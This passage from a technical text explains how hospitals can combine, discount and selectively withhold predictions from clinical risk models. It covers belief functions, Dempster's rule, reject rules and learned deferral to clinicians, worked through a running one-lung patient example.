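An update can improve a model's average performance and still introduce errors for patients the old model handled correctly. *Updating Clinical Risk Stratification Models Using Rank-Based Compatibility* (Ötles, Denton and Wiens, 2023) describes two measures of how much of the old model's correct behaviour survives. The earlier measure, by Bansal and colleagues, is the share of patients the old model classified correctly whom the new model also classifies correctly. It depends on the thresholds the hospital chooses for the two models.

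Ötles and colleagues proposed a measure that doesn't need a threshold. It uses pairs of patients in which one had the outcome and the other didn't:

$$C=\frac{\text{pairs that both models rank correctly}}{\text{pairs that the old model ranks correctly}}$$

In their example, the old model ranks 26 of 30 pairs correctly and the new one ranks 28 correctly. The new model gets one of the old model's 26 correct pairs wrong, so $C=25/26=0.96$. When the new AUROC is at least as high as the old one, and both are above 0.5, $C$ must be at least

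$$\frac{\text{old AUROC}+\text{new AUROC}-1}{\text{old AUROC}}.$$

An update that raises the AUROC from 0.80 to 0.85 could therefore have a compatibility as low as 0.81. In that case, it would reverse 19% of the pairs that the old model ranked correctly.

Ötles and colleagues also added compatibility to the training objective. On MIMIC-III, this raised $C$ from 0.947 to 0.966. The AUROC was 0.009 lower, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of 0.030 to a gain of 0.011, so the effect on accuracy is uncertain. They did not test whether clinicians worked better with the more compatible models. Like AUROC, $C$ is an average, so it can stay high even when predictions get worse for the few patients with one lung.

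### Four combinations and what to do

The size of the change and the novelty checks together suggest what staff should do next.

| | Every source in-distribution | At least one source OOD |
|---|---|---|
| **Small change** | Use the combined prediction as usual. | Tell staff which source is OOD, and don't treat agreement between the sources as confirmation. |
| **Large change** | Show the separate predictions and look for real new information. If there is none, test the other causes. | Have a clinician check the OOD source before anyone acts on the combined prediction. The hospital may then discount the source or withhold the prediction. |

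Two OOD sources that agree are easy to overlook because they don't produce a large change. If B had given the one-lung patient 8% instead of 99%, the pool would have given about 9%, a change of only 0.12 from A's prediction. But both models could have underestimated the risk if neither's training data included anyone with one lung.

A third source may not help either. Under the main rule that Geng tested, the system follows any two strong scores that agree. If the first two do, the system answers without requesting a third, which wouldn't change the answer anyway. The hospital should therefore run the novelty checks on every patient, including those whose predictions barely change.

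The actual one-lung patient has a large change in the combined prediction and an OOD image. Removing B brings the prediction back to 10%, and the copies of B all give similar risks, so extrapolation by B is the most likely cause. This doesn't prove that the patient is safe, so a radiologist who knows about the operation should check the X-ray for a new problem in the remaining lung. If there is none, the hospital has good reason to distrust B's 99%, but A's 10% may still be too low.

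## Discounting a model or data source that does not cover the patient

Until a radiologist has checked the X-ray, Model B's 99% estimate for the one-lung patient could still be right. Discounting keeps B in the combined prediction but reduces its influence. Lowering B's estimate to 50% would not do this, because 50% is still a high risk on a ward where only 5% of patients deteriorate. The hospital needs a way to record that B's estimate carries little information about this patient.

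### Mass on "cannot say"

Belief functions provide such a way. The idea began with Arthur Dempster's statistical work in the 1960s, which Glenn Shafer turned into a theory of evidence in 1976 (Huang, 2023, *Medical Image Segmentation with Belief Function Theory and Deep Learning*).

For a yes-or-no outcome, each source has one unit of belief, called mass, which we divide among "event", "no event" and "cannot say". If a source has 0.6 on "event", 0.1 on "no event" and 0.3 on "cannot say", the belief in the event is 0.6. Its plausibility is 0.9, because the 0.3 on "cannot say" doesn't count against the event. An ordinary probability is the special case with no mass on "cannot say", where belief and plausibility are equal.

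Discounting keeps a share β of each mass and moves the rest to "cannot say":

$$m'(\text{event})=\beta\,m(\text{event}),\qquad m'(\text{no event})=\beta\,m(\text{no event}),$$

$$m'(\text{cannot say})=1-\beta+\beta\,m(\text{cannot say}).$$

Here β is the reliability coefficient. At 1 it leaves the source unchanged, and at 0 it removes the source's influence. *Deep evidential fusion with uncertainty quantification and reliability learning* (Huang, Ruan and colleagues, 2023) explains that we adopt a source's opinion if it is reliable and learn nothing from it otherwise. An unreliable source is therefore not evidence for the opposite conclusion. With β = 0.2, B's 99% becomes 0.198 on "event", 0.002 on "no event" and 0.8 on "cannot say".

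### Combining the discounted models

Dempster's rule combines two sources by multiplying each mass from one by each mass from the other. The product of "event" with "event" or "cannot say" counts towards "event", and the same applies to "no event". The rule discards the products of "event" with "no event" because they are contradictory. Their total is the conflict $\kappa$, and the rule divides the remaining products by $1-\kappa$ so that they add up to 1.

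Without discounting, A's masses for the one-lung patient are 0.1 for "event" and 0.9 for "no event", and B's are 0.99 and 0.01. The products are 0.099 for "event" and 0.009 for "no event", and the conflict is 0.892. The combined risk is 0.099/(0.099 + 0.009) = 91.7%.

Suppose the hospital gives A a coefficient of 0.9 and B a coefficient of 0.2. A keeps most of its influence because its inputs are ordinary for this patient, but it loses some because none of those inputs records the missing lung.

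| | B: event, 0.198 | B: no event, 0.002 | B: cannot say, 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: event, 0.09** | event, 0.0178 | conflict, 0.0002 | event, 0.0720 |
| **A: no event, 0.81** | conflict, 0.1604 | no event, 0.0016 | no event, 0.6480 |
| **A: cannot say, 0.1** | event, 0.0198 | no event, 0.0002 | cannot say, 0.0800 |

The products for "event" add up to 0.1096, and the conflict is 0.1606. Dividing by 1 − 0.1606 = 0.8394 gives a belief of 13.1% that the patient will deteriorate and a plausibility of 22.6%. The usual single-number summary, the pignistic probability, splits the mass on "cannot say" equally between the two outcomes, which gives 17.8%.

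The range from 13.1% to 22.6% depends on coefficients that the hospital chose. It is not a confidence interval, and the true risk could lie outside it. The next table keeps A's coefficient at 0.9 and varies B's.

| B's coefficient | Belief | Plausibility | Single number | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.0% | 19.0% | 14.0% | 0 |
| 0.2 | 13.1% | 22.6% | 17.8% | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 23.2% | 31.6% | 27.4% | 0.40 |
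| 0.8 | 47.1% | 52.7% | 49.9% | 0.64 |
| 0.9 | 64.3% | 67.9% | 66.1% | 0.72 |
| 1 | 95.4% | 95.4% | 95.4% | 0.80 |

The answer changes slowly at low coefficients and quickly near 1. A discounted source can change the ratio between the plausibilities of the two outcomes by a factor of at most $1/(1-\beta)$, which is 1.25 at a coefficient of 0.2, 2 at 0.5 and 10 at 0.9. This limits the effect of an overconfident network. If B's estimate were 99.99% instead of 99%, the single number at a coefficient of 0.2 would rise only from 17.8% to 17.9%.

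The figure in the bottom row is higher than the undiscounted 91.7% because A, the source that disagrees with B, is still discounted in that row. Discounting one source always gives the others relatively more influence, so a hospital shouldn't discount A as a general precaution without considering how B's greater influence will affect the combined result.

### What the combined number can hide

In the undiscounted calculation, 89% of the product mass was in conflict. Dempster's rule discarded it, so a reader cannot tell from the resulting 91.7% that the models disagreed. In a well-known and more extreme example by the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, one doctor is 99% sure of meningitis and gives a brain tumour 1%, while another is 99% sure of concussion and also gives a tumour 1%. The tumour is the only diagnosis that neither doctor rules out, so Dempster's rule assigns it a belief of 100%.

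Mild discounting removes the paradox. With a coefficient of 0.9 for both doctors, meningitis and concussion each get a belief of 47%, the tumour gets 1%, and 5% stays on "cannot say". Huang also recommends discounting sources that conflict strongly, and notes that the rule can't combine two sources that contradict each other completely.

Reporting the conflict next to the combined risk is helpful, but the conflict does not measure only disagreement. Two models that both give a risk of 50% have a conflict of 0.5, although their predictions are identical. The hospital should compare a patient's conflict with the values for ordinary patients, as it did with the change on combining.

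The combination rule also ignores the base rate. If both models give a patient a 10% risk, twice the ward's base rate, combining undiscounted masses of 0.1 for the event and 0.9 against it gives a risk of 1.2%. The rule treats each 10% as strong evidence against the event, even though both models put the patient's risk above the ward's average. The Bayesian product avoids this by measuring each prediction relative to the base rate.

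The single-number summary has the opposite bias. If the hospital ignored both models completely, all the mass would be on "cannot say", and splitting it equally between the two outcomes would give every patient a 50% risk. On a ward with a 5% base rate, it makes more sense to give 5% of that mass to "event". For the one-lung patient, this lowers the summary from 17.8% to 13.5%. Huang and colleagues instead rescale the plausibilities of the outcomes to add up to 1, which would give 20.6%. A hospital therefore has to choose the summary before it sets an alarm threshold.

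Dempster's rule also assumes that the sources are independent. Suppose the hospital treated the five retrained copies of Model B as five sources, each with an estimate of about 99% and a coefficient of 0.2. The single number would rise from 17.8% to 37.6%, even though all five copies were trained on the same images and given the same X-ray. The hospital should average the copies and discount the average once.

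An experiment with intensive-care records suggests that dividing data into more sources can be unhelpful. In *Towards accurate and reliable ICU outcome prediction*, Ruan, Tan and colleagues (2025) used Dempster's rule to combine a model of structured records with a model of clinical notes. They also divided the same data into eight sources, such as laboratory tests, treatments and nursing notes. Two sources worked better than eight on most measures, including AUROC. Dependence between the sources is a plausible reason, but dividing the data further also prevents each model from learning how variables in different sources interact.

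### Reliability that depends on the outcome

A source may be informative about one outcome and not about another. Contextual discounting gives it a separate coefficient for each outcome, which is our belief that the source is reliable if that outcome is the true one. The plausibility of outcome $k$ becomes

$$pl'_k=1-\beta_k+\beta_k\,pl_k.$$

Huang and colleagues give the example of a cardiologist who examines a patient with either heart disease or lung disease. The cardiologist puts 0.7 on heart disease, 0.2 on lung disease and 0.1 on "cannot say". The opinion is fully reliable if the patient has heart disease, but only 60% reliable if they have lung disease. After discounting, the plausibility of heart disease stays at 0.8, and the plausibility of lung disease rises from 0.3 to 0.58.

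The belief in heart disease falls from 0.7 to 0.42, even though the cardiologist is a heart specialist, because the cardiologist's evidence for heart disease is also evidence against lung disease, and we have less reason to trust the cardiologist about lung disease. With two outcomes, discounting multiplies the mass on each one by the coefficient for the other.

Model B has a similar imbalance. It may give a stable patient with one lung a high risk because of the white side, so its coefficient for "no event" should be low, perhaps 0.1. If its coefficient for "event" is 0.9, its 99% leaves only 0.099 on "event", and 0.892 goes to "cannot say". But if B gave a one-lung patient a risk of 1%, 0.891 would stay on "no event". With these coefficients, a low risk from B could still reassure staff, but a high one would hardly alarm them. That would be dangerous unless the hospital had checked that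 B detects deterioration in people with one lung, which B's training data can't show.

Researchers have mainly tested contextual discounting on tumour outlines. Huang, Denoeux and colleagues (2022), in *Evidence fusion with contextual discounting for multi-modality medical image segmentation*, used four types of MRI scan from each of 1,251 patients with brain tumours. A separate network analysed each type of scan, and training determined one coefficient for each combination of scan type and tumour region. The average Dice score, which measures overlap with an expert's outline from 0 to 100, rose from 87.5 to 88.4 with one network design and from 89.7 to 90.1 with another. The calibration error fell from 2.35% to 2.04% and from 4.46% to 4.05%.

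Huang and colleagues extended the method to lymphoma in 2023, using PET and CT scans from 173 patients. PET shows how active tissue is, and CT shows anatomy. The Dice score rose from 77.0 for a standard network to 81.1, but a network that used only their method of assigning belief masses, without the separate fusion, scored 80.5. On the brain scans, the largest gain was for the dead or non-enhancing core of the tumour, where the score rose from 74.0 to 80.5.

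Neither study compared its results with the same fusion without discounting. The gains could therefore come partly from analysing each type of scan separately.

The learned coefficients broadly agree with what radiologists know. In the 2022 study, FLAIR, a type of MRI on which swelling looks bright, had a coefficient of 0.86 for swelling around the tumour but only 0.07 for the part of the tumour that takes up contrast dye. In the 2023 study, which used the same collection of scans but a different network, the coefficients were 0.88 and 0.26, so they depend on the network as well as the scan.

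The coefficients are also a poor guide to how accurate a source is alone. In the 2022 study, scans with contrast dye had a higher coefficient for swelling than FLAIR (0.97 compared with 0.86), but FLAIR alone outlined the swelling better, with a Dice score of 77 compared with 68. In the lymphoma study, CT had a coefficient of 0.975 for tumours, but a standard network given only the CT scan had a Dice score of 54. A source can have a high coefficient because it already puts most of its mass on "cannot say" when it has little information, so further discounting is unnecessary.

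For the one-lung patient, these coefficients have the same main limitation as stacking weights. Training fixes them for all patients, so B's coefficient will be close to 1 if B is accurate for nearly all of them.

### Weighting models by how well their data cover the patient

A different approach gives each model a weight that depends on the patient. In *Domain Adaptation with Multiple Sources* (2008), Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh proposed weighting each model's prediction $p_i$ by the density $D_i(x)$ of its training data at the patient's values $x$:

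$$p=\frac{\sum_i \lambda_i D_i(x)\,p_i}{\sum_i \lambda_i D_i(x)}$$

Suppose one model was trained on adults and another on children. A linear pool with fixed weights would mix the adult model's extrapolation into the prediction for every child. Density weighting relies almost entirely on the model trained on the patient's own age group.

Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh proved a guarantee for new patients who are a mixture of the training populations, with the λs as the proportions. If the same inputs imply the same outcome in every population, the combination's average error is no larger than the largest error any model makes on its own population. A fixed average has no such guarantee.

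Their theorem assumes that all the models use the same inputs. A density for vital signs and a density for chest images have different units, so the hospital would first have to put them on a similar scale, for example by dividing each by the typical density among that model's in-distribution patients. Suppose this relative density is 0.5 for A and 0.02 for B. With equal λs, A's weight is 0.5/0.52 = 96.2% and B's is 3.8%, so the combined risk is 0.962 × 10% + 0.038 × 99% = 13.4%.

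The serious flaw is that the weights always add up to 1. If both relative densities were a thousand times smaller, 0.0005 and 0.00002, the patient would be unlike anyone in either model's training data, but the formula would still give A 96% of the weight and the result would still be 13.4%. The theorem doesn't apply to such a patient, because no mixture of the training populations would contain them.

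The hospital therefore needs an absolute check as well, such as the novelty threshold for each source. It could also add the base rate to the formula as a third prediction with a fixed weight. With a weight of 0.05, the result for the one-lung patient would be 12.7%. If both densities were a thousand times smaller, the result would fall to 5.1%, close to the base rate.

Density estimates have weaknesses, as the tests of novelty scores showed. In an image representation with hundreds of dimensions, a small change in the image can also change the density by many orders of magnitude, so one model may get nearly all the weight for no good reason.

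### Shrinking towards the base rate

A hospital that doesn't want to use belief functions can move a doubtful prediction towards the base rate $\pi$:

$$\text{log-odds}(p')=\text{log-odds}(\pi)+\beta\,[\text{log-odds}(p)-\text{log-odds}(\pi)]$$

A coefficient of 0.2 reduces B's 99% to 19.2%. Applying coefficients of 0.9 and 0.2 to the two terms of the Bayesian product gives a combined risk of 31.8%. This formula handles the base rate correctly, so ignoring both models returns the base rate of 5% instead of 50%.

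Shrinking the log-odds doesn't limit the influence of an extreme estimate. If B's estimate were 99.99%, the combined risk would rise from 31.8% to 54.0%, compared with a rise of 0.1 percentage points under belief functions. The hospital could cap B's log-odds before shrinking them. A coefficient that works in one formula can't be reused in another, since coefficients of 0.9 and 0.2 gave 17.8% with belief functions and 31.8% with shrunken log-odds.

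The 5% base rate may also be too low for someone with one lung, so moving their estimated risk towards it could be a mistake even when the model's prediction is unreliable.

### Falling back to one source

The simplest remedy is to drop B when its input is OOD and use A's 10%. Staff can understand this rule easily, and the hospital can validate A's predictions separately. But the rule needs a sharp threshold, so patients just above and just below it may get very different predictions.

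Falling back to one source may reduce accuracy less than developers expect, because some of the apparent benefit of fusion can come from extra training. Deng and Wang (2026), in *Fusion Gains Depend on the Implementation and the Calibration Target*, tested this on 18 tasks, most of them outside medicine, such as predicting rent, traffic and air pollution. They compared two-source models with single-source models that had the same number of learning stages. One fusion method improved the score by 6.0% over a single-source model without the extra stage, but by only 0.1% over one with it.

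Whether a second source helped also depended on the fusion method. The results of four methods agreed on this for only 3 of the 18 tasks. On 12 tasks, at least one method showed a clear gain and another a clear loss.

Deng and Wang then used held-out data to decide, for each task, whether to use both sources or only the better one. Compared with always using the matched single source, this improved average scores by 2.2% to 6.3%, depending on the fusion method and how they calibrated the predictions. It did worse than the single source in 4% to 6% of runs with one type of calibration, and in 19% to 23% of runs with the other for three of the four fusion methods. The work is a preprint and has not been peer reviewed. The results support testing a fallback against fusion, but because they chose once for each task, not for each patient, the results can't show when to drop Model B for an individual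 patient.

A data source can also be missing altogether. *Evidential Fusion Network for Multimodal Survival Prediction under Missing Modalities* (Xing, Mo and colleagues, 2026) predicts cancer survival from tissue slides and gene activity. For each source, the model produces an estimated survival time and a strength of evidence $h$. It averages the estimates on a log scale, with weights proportional to $\ln(1+h)$. A missing source has $h = 0$ and therefore no weight, so the model uses only the available source and does not fill in missing values.

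The logarithm gives weak sources more weight than they would get if weights were proportional to strength. If the strengths are 10 and 1, the weaker source gets 22% of the weight instead of 9%.

The table shows Harrell's C for four cancers. In the last two columns, 60% of the training patients lacked one of the two sources.

| Cancer | Complete training data: slides only | Complete training data: both | 60% missing: slides only | 60% missing: both |
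|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast | 0.720 | 0.740 | 0.686 | 0.715 |
| Lung | 0.638 | 0.655 | 0.631 | 0.637 |
| Stomach | 0.586 | 0.555 | 0.611 | 0.576 |
| Kidney | 0.801 | 0.801 | 0.793 | 0.753 |

When 60% of the training patients lacked one source and the test patients had both, the model had a higher C than the alternatives for all four cancers. But for stomach cancer, its predictions were better without the gene data. The differences are uncertain because the standard deviations across the five test splits ranged from 0.06 to 0.11. Xing and colleagues removed sources at random to simulate missing data, but hospitals may skip an expensive test for reasons related to the patient's health.

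### Where reliability coefficients come from

Huang and colleagues list four ways to obtain a coefficient: agreement with other sources, expert opinion, knowledge of the context, and learning from data. Relying on agreement would be risky for the one-lung patient, because A and B disagree and we can't tell from their predictions alone which is wrong. The opinion of a radiologist who knows about the operation is a better guide.

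Learning can produce coefficients that vary between patients. Huang, Ruan, Xing and their colleagues all used layers of prototypes, which are typical points in a network's internal representation. In the version for yes-or-no outcomes, the support from one prototype at distance $d$ from the patient is

$$s=a\,e^{-\gamma d^2},$$

where training sets $a$ and $\gamma$. The prototype puts a mass of $s$ on the outcomes and $1-s$ on "cannot say". If $a$ is 0.9 and $\gamma$ is 0.5, the mass on "cannot say" is 45% at a distance of 1 and 99% at a distance of 3. An unfamiliar patient should therefore lead to more ignorance automatically. This is an advantage over the evidential networks described earlier, whose evidence doesn't have to shrink with distance.

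But if the network represents a missing lung the same way as a collapsed one, the patient will be close to a prototype and the mass on "cannot say" will be small.

The intensive-care study by Ruan and colleagues relied on this mechanism and did not discount either source separately. Among 38,469 patients, 11.8% of whom died, the best combined model predicted death with an AUROC of 0.853, compared with 0.843 for the best model that used only structured records. The lowest Brier score among the combined models was 0.118, an improvement on 0.161 for the best existing method the researchers tried.

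However, predicting a risk of 11.8% for every patient would give a better score, 0.104. The model probably did worse because training counted each death about 7.5 times as heavily as each survival, which pushes predicted risks up. The model ranked patients well, but a hospital would have to recalibrate the predicted risks before using them. The test patients were a random sample from the same database, so the study doesn't show whether the mass on "cannot say" rises for OOD patients.

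*CRS-Triage* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) predicts one of five levels of urgency for emergency department visits from structured data, such as vital signs, and from the text of the patient's main complaint. It calculates the reliability of each source separately for each visit. For the structured data, reliability is the share of variables that staff recorded, weighted by importance. For the text, it depends on the text's length and the certainty of the text model's prediction. The system also measures how much the predictions from the two sources disagree.

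It uses these measures to give each source a weight between 0 and 1. The weights don't have to add up to 1, so it can discount every source at once, which density weighting can't do. Suppose there are only two outcomes, and one source has evidence of 8 for the first while the other has evidence of 8 for the second. Weights of 0.5 each leave evidence of 4 for each outcome and a vacuity of 0.2. Lowering both weights to 0.1 leaves evidence of 0.8 for each outcome and raises the vacuity to 0.56.

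In tests on 418,100 visits to one hospital's emergency department, split into training and test patients, the system rated 9.6% of patients as less urgent than they were, compared with 13.1% for a similar model without the reliability weights. Most of the improvement seems to come from a heavier training penalty for underestimating urgency. The rate was 13.0% when underestimates and overestimates were penalized equally, and about 11.1% when only the reliability estimates were removed. A second dataset gave similar results.

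The reliability estimates did help detect errors, with an AUROC of 0.78 for the structured-data model and 0.81 for the text model. When Qiang and colleagues replaced patients' complaints with those of patients at a different level of urgency, the disagreement measure detected the swaps with an AUROC of 0.82. The system can also defer uncertain cases. When it made predictions for 80% of patients and deferred the rest, it underestimated urgency in 4.7% of the patients it made predictions for, compared with 5.1% for a method that selected cases by the expected cost of an error.

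But a complete record can still be unlike the data the model was trained on. The structured-data formula would give the highest possible reliability to a record with a temperature of 390 °C and no missing values. It would do the same for the one-lung patient if staff had recorded every vital sign, so hospitals would still need to add a novelty score.

### When the discounted source was right

The hospital has to use past patients with known outcomes to estimate how novelty relates to error, because a novelty score doesn't convert directly into a reliability coefficient. For example, the one-lung image's p-value of 0.011 doesn't mean that B has a 1.1% chance of being reliable.

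Suppose the hospital finds 100 past patients with an OOD image for whom A predicted a risk of about 10% and B about 99%, and 30 of them deteriorated. With A's coefficient at 0.9, a coefficient of about 0.55 for B makes the combined risk 30%, so 0.2 would have been too low. But the hospital may find only ten such patients. If three of them deteriorated, the 95% confidence interval for the risk would run from 7% to 65%, which is compatible with almost any coefficient from 0 to 0.9. The choice would then depend mostly on clinical judgement, and the hospital should record who made it and why.

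Discounting could harm some of the same 100 patients. If the alarm threshold is 20%, the undiscounted risk of 91.7% raises an alarm for all of them, and 70 of the alarms are false. A coefficient of 0.2 lowers the risk to 17.8% and cancels every alarm, including those for the 30 patients who deteriorate. Having someone check the source would be much safer than relying on the lower risk alone.

For the one-lung patient, the hospital should therefore show A's 10%, B's 99%, the discounted result and the reason for discounting B. The radiologist should still do the check even though 17.8% is below the alarm threshold. If A's data were also OOD, the hospital would have to discount both models, and it might be better to withhold the prediction.

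## Deciding when to withhold a prediction and who takes the case

With Model B discounted, the one-lung patient's combined risk is 17.8%. The hospital can do nothing, raise an alarm, or withhold the prediction and ask a clinician to review the patient. The best choice depends on how serious each kind of mistake would be.

### Chow's reject rule

Chow's reject rule chooses the option with the lowest expected cost. Suppose a missed deterioration costs 20, a false alarm costs 1 and a review costs 0.5, and the reviewer always reaches the right answer. For a patient with risk $p$, the expected costs are:

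| Option | Expected cost | At 17.8% | At 99.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | $20p$ | 3.56 | 19.90 |
| Raise an alarm | $1-p$ | 0.82 | 0.005 |
| Review | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Review has a lower expected loss than doing nothing when $20p>0.5$, and a lower expected loss than an alarm when $1-p>0.5$, so patients with a risk between 2.5% and 50% go to review. The one-lung patient, at 17.8%, is in this range. The Bayesian product without discounting puts the same patient's risk at 99.5%, which triggers an alarm.

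Without a reviewer, the hospital would raise an alarm at any risk above 1/21, or 4.8%. The 20% alarm threshold in the discounting example would suit a ward where a missed deterioration is only four times as bad as a false alarm.

Chow's rule is often written with the same penalty for both kinds of error, which is a poor choice for a ward. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives a version in which the penalty is 1 for an error and $c$ for abstaining, and the system abstains when the risk is between $c$ and $1-c$. If $c$ is 0.2, that range is 20% to 80%, and the system would classify the one-lung patient as stable.

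The result also depends on assuming that reviewers are perfect. If they miss 10% of deteriorations, the expected cost of a review is $0.5+2p$, and the range of $p$ in which review is the best option shrinks to between 2.8% and 16.7%. For the one-lung patient, an alarm would then have a slightly lower expected cost than a review (0.82 compared with 0.86).

### Why the rule needs a separate novelty check

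All of this arithmetic depends on the predicted risk being correct. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that Chow's rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites Fumera and colleagues, who found that the rule did badly when the probability estimates were far off and proposed a separate threshold for each class.

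Some wrong predictions do much more harm than others. If the one-lung patient's true risk is 10% and the system raises an alarm because it computed 99.5%, the expected loss is 0.9, compared with 0.5 for a review. But if the system gives an OOD patient a 1% risk and the true risk is 30%, it does nothing, and the expected loss is 6. The novelty check is therefore most valuable for patients the system rates as low-risk.

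Creux, Zehraoui and colleagues (2023), in *A3SOM, abstained explainable semi-supervised neural network based on self-organizing map*, describe two rules for abstaining. A model abstains under the ambiguity rule when its two highest class probabilities are close, and under the distance rule when even the highest probability is low, because the patient may not belong to any known class.

This works for a network that scores each class separately, since all the scores can be low at once. But Model A's two probabilities always add up to 100%. If the higher one is 90%, the gap is 80 points, so the two rules use the same information and neither can reveal that a patient is unfamiliar.

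The hospital should therefore check novelty first and send flagged patients to review whatever their predicted risk. If that risk is very high, the review is urgent, because the prediction may still be right. The hospital can use conformal p-values to set the threshold for a flag. In the earlier example with 10,000 patients, the detector flagged 610, and reviewing them all would cost 305. That is about the cost of 15 missed deteriorations, so the check has to prevent at least 16 to justify that cost, or somewhat fewer if some of these patients would have been reviewed anyway.

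### Reading a risk-coverage curve

Selective prediction means issuing only the predictions that pass a confidence threshold. A risk-coverage curve plots the share of issued predictions that are wrong (risk) against the share of patients who get a prediction (coverage). To draw the curve, developers rank patients by the model's confidence and compute the error rate for the top 10%, the top 20% and so on.

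The error rate should fall as coverage falls. If it stays flat, withholding predictions by confidence score does no better than withholding them at random. If it rises, the model is wrong more often when it is more confident.

*Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction in Brain-Tumour MRI Classification* gives one measured point on such a curve. The classifier was wrong on 34 of 1,000 images. The system withheld 18 predictions, 12 of them wrong, so the error rate fell from 3.40% for all the images to 2.24% for the rest. Withholding 18 at random would have left it at about 3.4%, and a perfect confidence score would have lowered it to 1.6%. The rule was therefore good at choosing which predictions to withhold, but the system still issued 22 wrong ones.

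The low-coverage end of a curve is unreliable because it is calculated from few patients. When Young, Fernandez and colleagues (2021) ran a test on 100 skin images in *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness*, accuracy dropped from 100% to 87.5% at 8% coverage because the eighth most confident prediction was wrong.

A curve can also look good while the system withholds the predictions that matter most. Suppose a ward has three equal groups of patients, with correctly predicted risks of 2%, 10% and 40%, and the model predicts "stable" for everyone below 50%. Predictions for the 40% group have the highest entropy, so the system withholds them first. The error rate falls from 17% to 6%. But the withheld group contains 77% of the patients who will deteriorate, and the AUROC among the remaining patients falls from 0.79 to 0.68 because it no longer reflects how well the model separates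 the 40% group from the others.

### When withholding makes the remaining predictions worse

In *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026) found similar drops in real data. They used several models to predict 25 conditions from intensive-care records and chest X-rays, and withheld the predictions with the highest entropy. MedFuse, a network by Hayat and colleagues that combines both sources, performed best, but its average AUROC fell from 0.739 with no predictions withheld to 0.705 when they averaged over the range of thresholds. The records-only model fell from 0.681 to 0.625 and the X-ray-only model from 0.654 to 0.643.

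Lechuga López and colleagues attribute the problem to poor calibration for patients who have the condition. MedFuse's average calibration error was 2.08 percentage points overall but 49.2 among these patients. Conditions with higher error in this group tended to benefit less from selective prediction, and the same pattern held for two other fusion networks.

A large error in this group doesn't necessarily mean that the predicted risks are wrong, though. If a model correctly gives everyone a 10% risk, its overall calibration error is 0. But it is 90% confident that each patient who has the condition doesn't have it, so the error among those patients is 90 percentage points. The rarity of a condition could therefore produce both the large calibration error and the fall in AUROC. Either way, the model is confidently wrong about many patients with rare conditions, so a confidence threshold won't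 send them to review.

Temperature scaling, which divides all the log-odds by the same number, left the selective AUROC at 0.705 because it doesn't change the order in which the system withholds a condition's predictions. Giving rare conditions more weight in training raised the selective AUROC to 0.764, but the overall calibration error more than doubled, to 4.88 points, and the gains for individual conditions were rarely statistically significant. The study was retrospective and used one intensive-care benchmark with in-distribution patients, so it doesn't show what would happen with OOD patients.

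Young and colleagues trained networks that distinguished melanoma from ordinary moles about as well as dermatologists did. They trained some of these networks to abstain using the gambler's loss, a training objective that adds an option to decline to answer. These networks were not significantly better at selective prediction than standard ones (P = 0.327), though this doesn't prove that the two methods are equally good.

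The researchers also tested two kinds of skin growth that were absent from the training data. The networks trained to abstain did not reject these growths more often than melanomas, and a standard model was about as confident that they were melanomas as it was about real melanomas. On uncurated images from a veterans' teledermatology service, the standard model was right 77.2% of the time, compared with the 90.7% suggested by its results on the development data. A threshold that gives an acceptable error rate during development can therefore allow too many errors in a new clinic.

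### Learning when the clinician does better

The costs above are based on a reviewer who is equally accurate with every patient. Learning to defer instead estimates for each case whether the clinician or the model is more likely to be right. If the model's confidence is 70% and clinicians get such cases right 60% of the time, the model should still handle the case.

The best-known medical example is CoDoC, which Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, developed mainly at Google and DeepMind. It works with an existing diagnostic model that the hospital can't modify. The developers collect past cases with three facts about each one: the diagnostic model's confidence score $z$, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis. CoDoC maximizes a weighted sum of sensitivity (the share of people with the disease whom the system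 detects) and specificity (the share without it whom the system clears). Given that aim, the advantage of deferring at score $z$ is

$$A(z)=\lambda f_1(z)\,[s(z)-a(z)]+(1-\lambda)f_0(z)\,[t(z)-(1-a(z))].$$

Here $\lambda$ is the weight on sensitivity, and $f_1$ and $f_0$ measure how common the score is among people with and without the disease, respectively. At that score, clinicians detect a share $s$ of the people with the disease and clear a share $t$ of those without it. The value of $a$ is 1 if the diagnostic model predicts disease and 0 if it doesn't. CoDoC defers when $A(z)$ is positive.

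Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.5 and the model reports disease at two different scores. At both scores, clinicians would detect 80% of the disease and clear 70% of the healthy people. If 10% of people with the disease and 2% of healthy people get the higher score, the advantage of deferring is −0.010 + 0.007 = −0.003, so CoDoC uses the model's prediction. If 3% of people with the disease and 6% of healthy people get the lower score, the advantage is −0.003 + 0.021 = 0.018, so CoDoC defers to clinicians. When there are few past cases, many different thresholds can fit them equally well, so CoDoC smooths the estimates first.

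Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC on British mammograms from 25,856 women, 414 of whom had breast cancer. In Britain, two readers normally examine each mammogram, with a third opinion if needed. With CoDoC choosing which cases to defer to this process, specificity rose from 96.1% to 96.9% at about the same sensitivity, and the number of readings fell from 2.1 to 0.7 per woman. They report 25% fewer false positives, though the reduction calculated from these specificities is about 20%.

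With another setting, sensitivity rose from 67.6% to 71.0%, but specificity fell from 96.1% to 95.1%, which means about a quarter more false positives. The paper counted the lower specificity as no worse because it allowed a margin of five percentage points, which is wider than the original false-positive rate of 3.9%.

In tuberculosis screening in Bangladesh, CoDoC improved specificity for three of five commercial systems, by 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points. To find out why the two strongest systems did not benefit, the researchers trained CoDoC on the test cases themselves and allowed it up to ten ranges of scores for deferral. Even with these advantages, it hardly improved on either system, so no rule based on confidence alone could have helped much. A hospital could run the same test before paying for a deferral system.

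These tests replayed past readings, so they can't show how clinicians would behave if they received only the deferred cases. Dvijotham and colleagues call for prospective studies. A more basic limitation is that CoDoC receives only the confidence score, so it would treat B's 99% for the one-lung patient like any other 99%. Clinicians' record on ordinary images with that score is weak evidence about this one, so the novelty check still has to come before CoDoC.

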